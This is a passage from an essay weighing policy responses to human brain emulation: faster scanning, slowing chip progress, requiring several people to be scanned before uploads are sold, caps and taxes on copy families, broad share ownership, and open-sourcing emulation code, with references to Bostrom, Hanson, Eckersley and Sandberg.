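Not all of these writers want to prevent concentration. The summary of Bostrom's book lists a higher chance of a singleton as a point in favour of overhang. It also lists as a possible benefit of emulation that it would extend the front-runner's lead, leaving them time to develop AI with little disturbance. In Salamon's example, a leader who is four years ahead and has enough hardware to run uploads at a thousand times normal speed has four thousand years to design safety measures. Anyone who distrusts the leader will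 see that much extra time as a danger.

Bostrom mainly asked whether emulation should come before AI. If it did, the world would go through two upheavals, first when uploads arrived and again when somebody built a better AI. The second might be milder because uploads would already be numerous and fast, but he wasn't sure that the total risk would be lower. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubt that humans can control AI and who expect the two technologies to arrive close together. It now looks doubtful that they will, because AI systems already do skilled work, while the essay puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AI doesn't speed it up.

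### Faster brain research or slower chips

Faster work on scanning and neuroscience would reduce the overhang only if one of them would otherwise be the last requirement for emulation to be met. Expanding this work would be cheap, since emulation research receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, according to a guess in the essay. The other drawback is any help the work gives to AI developers.

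Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be ready to run when the first upload worked. They call this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. Scanning early would make it harder for copies of one mind to dominate, but one discovery about neurons could then cause a very sudden change, because many stored scans would be ready to run. Funding animal emulation first would give more warning, but probably fewer people would have been scanned by the time uploads worked. If I had to choose, I'd take the warning, because governments could use the extra time to pay for more scans.

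*Slowing Moore's Law* argues that governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories worldwide, since the industry is extremely centralised and its most advanced factories are expensive and vulnerable to states. Slower hardware progress would also reduce the overhang. In the earlier example, the world's processing power grew about 2,900-fold during the twenty years that neuroscience and scanning took. If performance per dollar improved only half as fast each year, processing power would grow about 80-fold, and the first upload would have roughly a thirty-sixth as much hardware to expand into.

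If computing was the obstacle, the same regulation would only postpone the first upload. In either case, the slowdown would affect everyone who uses computers, including doctors and scientists. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing chip progress as a possible precaution, but wondered who would want to do it. Regulators would also have to decide who could keep making and buying advanced chips, and approving only a few buyers would make the worst case in the table more likely.

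### Scanning more people before the first sale

A government or consortium could forbid the sale of uploads until it had scanned, say, ten people. This would work best if scanning was the slow step, because without the rule, copies of one person might be the only uploads in the labour market for years. The essay estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers to process the tissue. Scanning ten people would take 160,000 microscopes to finish in a year, or ten years with the original 16,000, which would wear out along the way.

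Modelling should cost less for each extra person. According to the essay, learning how neurons behave and change will probably be closer to a one-time expense for the whole field than a recurring one for each brain, since most differences between people lie in their wiring. Finding people to scan might be harder than covering the expense, because these scanning methods destroy the brain. Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them) if the law made it easier to experiment on them.

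The rule wouldn't stop one company from owning all ten families. It would also cost the first project its early income. In the earlier example, an owner with 1,000 copies could make $320 million a year. Under the rule, that money would go to a foreign competitor if the competitor's government had no such rule.

### Limits and taxes on copies

A cap on each copy family's share of hardware would address the same problem more directly. With the mid-2026 stock of chips and ten chips per upload, a 1 per cent cap would allow each family about 31,000 copies. If only ten people had been scanned, uploads could use no more than a tenth of the hardware. The cap would reduce output very little if AI systems used the rest, but a great deal if uploads were the best workers available.

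Regulators would struggle to define a family of copies, because copies become less alike over time. Hanson predicted "a zoo of entities of varying degrees of similarity", and an owner could retrain some copies and claim they were no longer related. A company with ten families could keep each one under its cap while controlling a tenth of the hardware, so a government worried about wealth or power would need a separate cap for owners.

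How easily a cap could be enforced would depend on how much hardware an upload needs. An upload running on 20,000 H100s would draw about 28 megawatts, enough for a small town, and an inspector could find it from electricity records. One running on ten chips would draw 14 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Hanson thought people might make copies covertly even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. A cap is therefore harder to enforce when the overhang is larger.

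Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them. Politicians could give the proceeds to people who lost out. He expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. In the labour market described earlier, where unrestricted copying stopped at 3.3 million copies, a tax of $20 for each hour a copy works would stop it at 2 million and raise $320 billion a year. The public would receive this revenue, which is close to the profit a family could make by limiting its own numbers.

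A flat tax would slow the leader without changing anybody's share. In the renting example, a $20 tax would make the copies double every month instead of tripling, so they would take eleven months instead of seven to reach 2 million. Rivals would gain four months to make an upload but would then pay the same tax. To reduce a leader's share, the rate would have to rise with the number of copies, which brings back the problem of deciding who belongs to which family.

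The tax would also have to apply to copies who worked inside the project and earned no wage, or the leader would keep its best engineers in-house. It would not hinder a government that ran its own copies, since the government would be paying itself. Hanson also noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. He warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise if people wanted to live in peace with them.

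### Sharing ownership and opening the code

Hanson's solution to inequality was for ordinary people to own the capital. He thought most people would get richer, even as their own wages fell, if most of them held similar shares of everything, including the firms that lend to uploads, and if enough of the uploads' wages went to repaying loans. In the earlier example, chip owners kept about $340 billion a year while chips were scarce. Split evenly among the residents of the United States, that would be $1,000 each a year. Replacing most people's wages would take a much larger upload economy or much broader holdings.

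People would have to buy shares before the news broke, because prices would jump afterwards. Many have little to invest except their future earnings, so Hanson proposed letting them trade part of their future wages for mutual fund shares. He also complained that tax laws encouraged people to put too much wealth into houses. Even with the right institutions, he expected that some people wouldn't diversify and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

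This measure works in every row of the table, but only against concentrated wealth. A million small shareholders can own a data centre while one chief executive decides what runs on it. The measure also wouldn't do much for the uploads. A contributor to the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations* argues that democracies are stable partly because people could overthrow the government. Uploads on private servers couldn't do that, so he doesn't expect governments to keep defending their rights. Hanson hoped to keep the peace by letting uploads live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Those institutions could still fail to protect uploads if a server's owner could switch them off.

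Publishing the emulation software would shorten the first project's lead more than any tax would. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open research and free software if the computers running emulations can be made secure. They think openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. The effect of openness also depends on how many owners the chips have. With many owners, open code would let dozens of groups start within weeks of each other, provided they had brain scans to run. If there were only a few, it would mostly shift the advantage from the people who made the first upload to the companies that already had the chips, which would no longer need to pay for the software.
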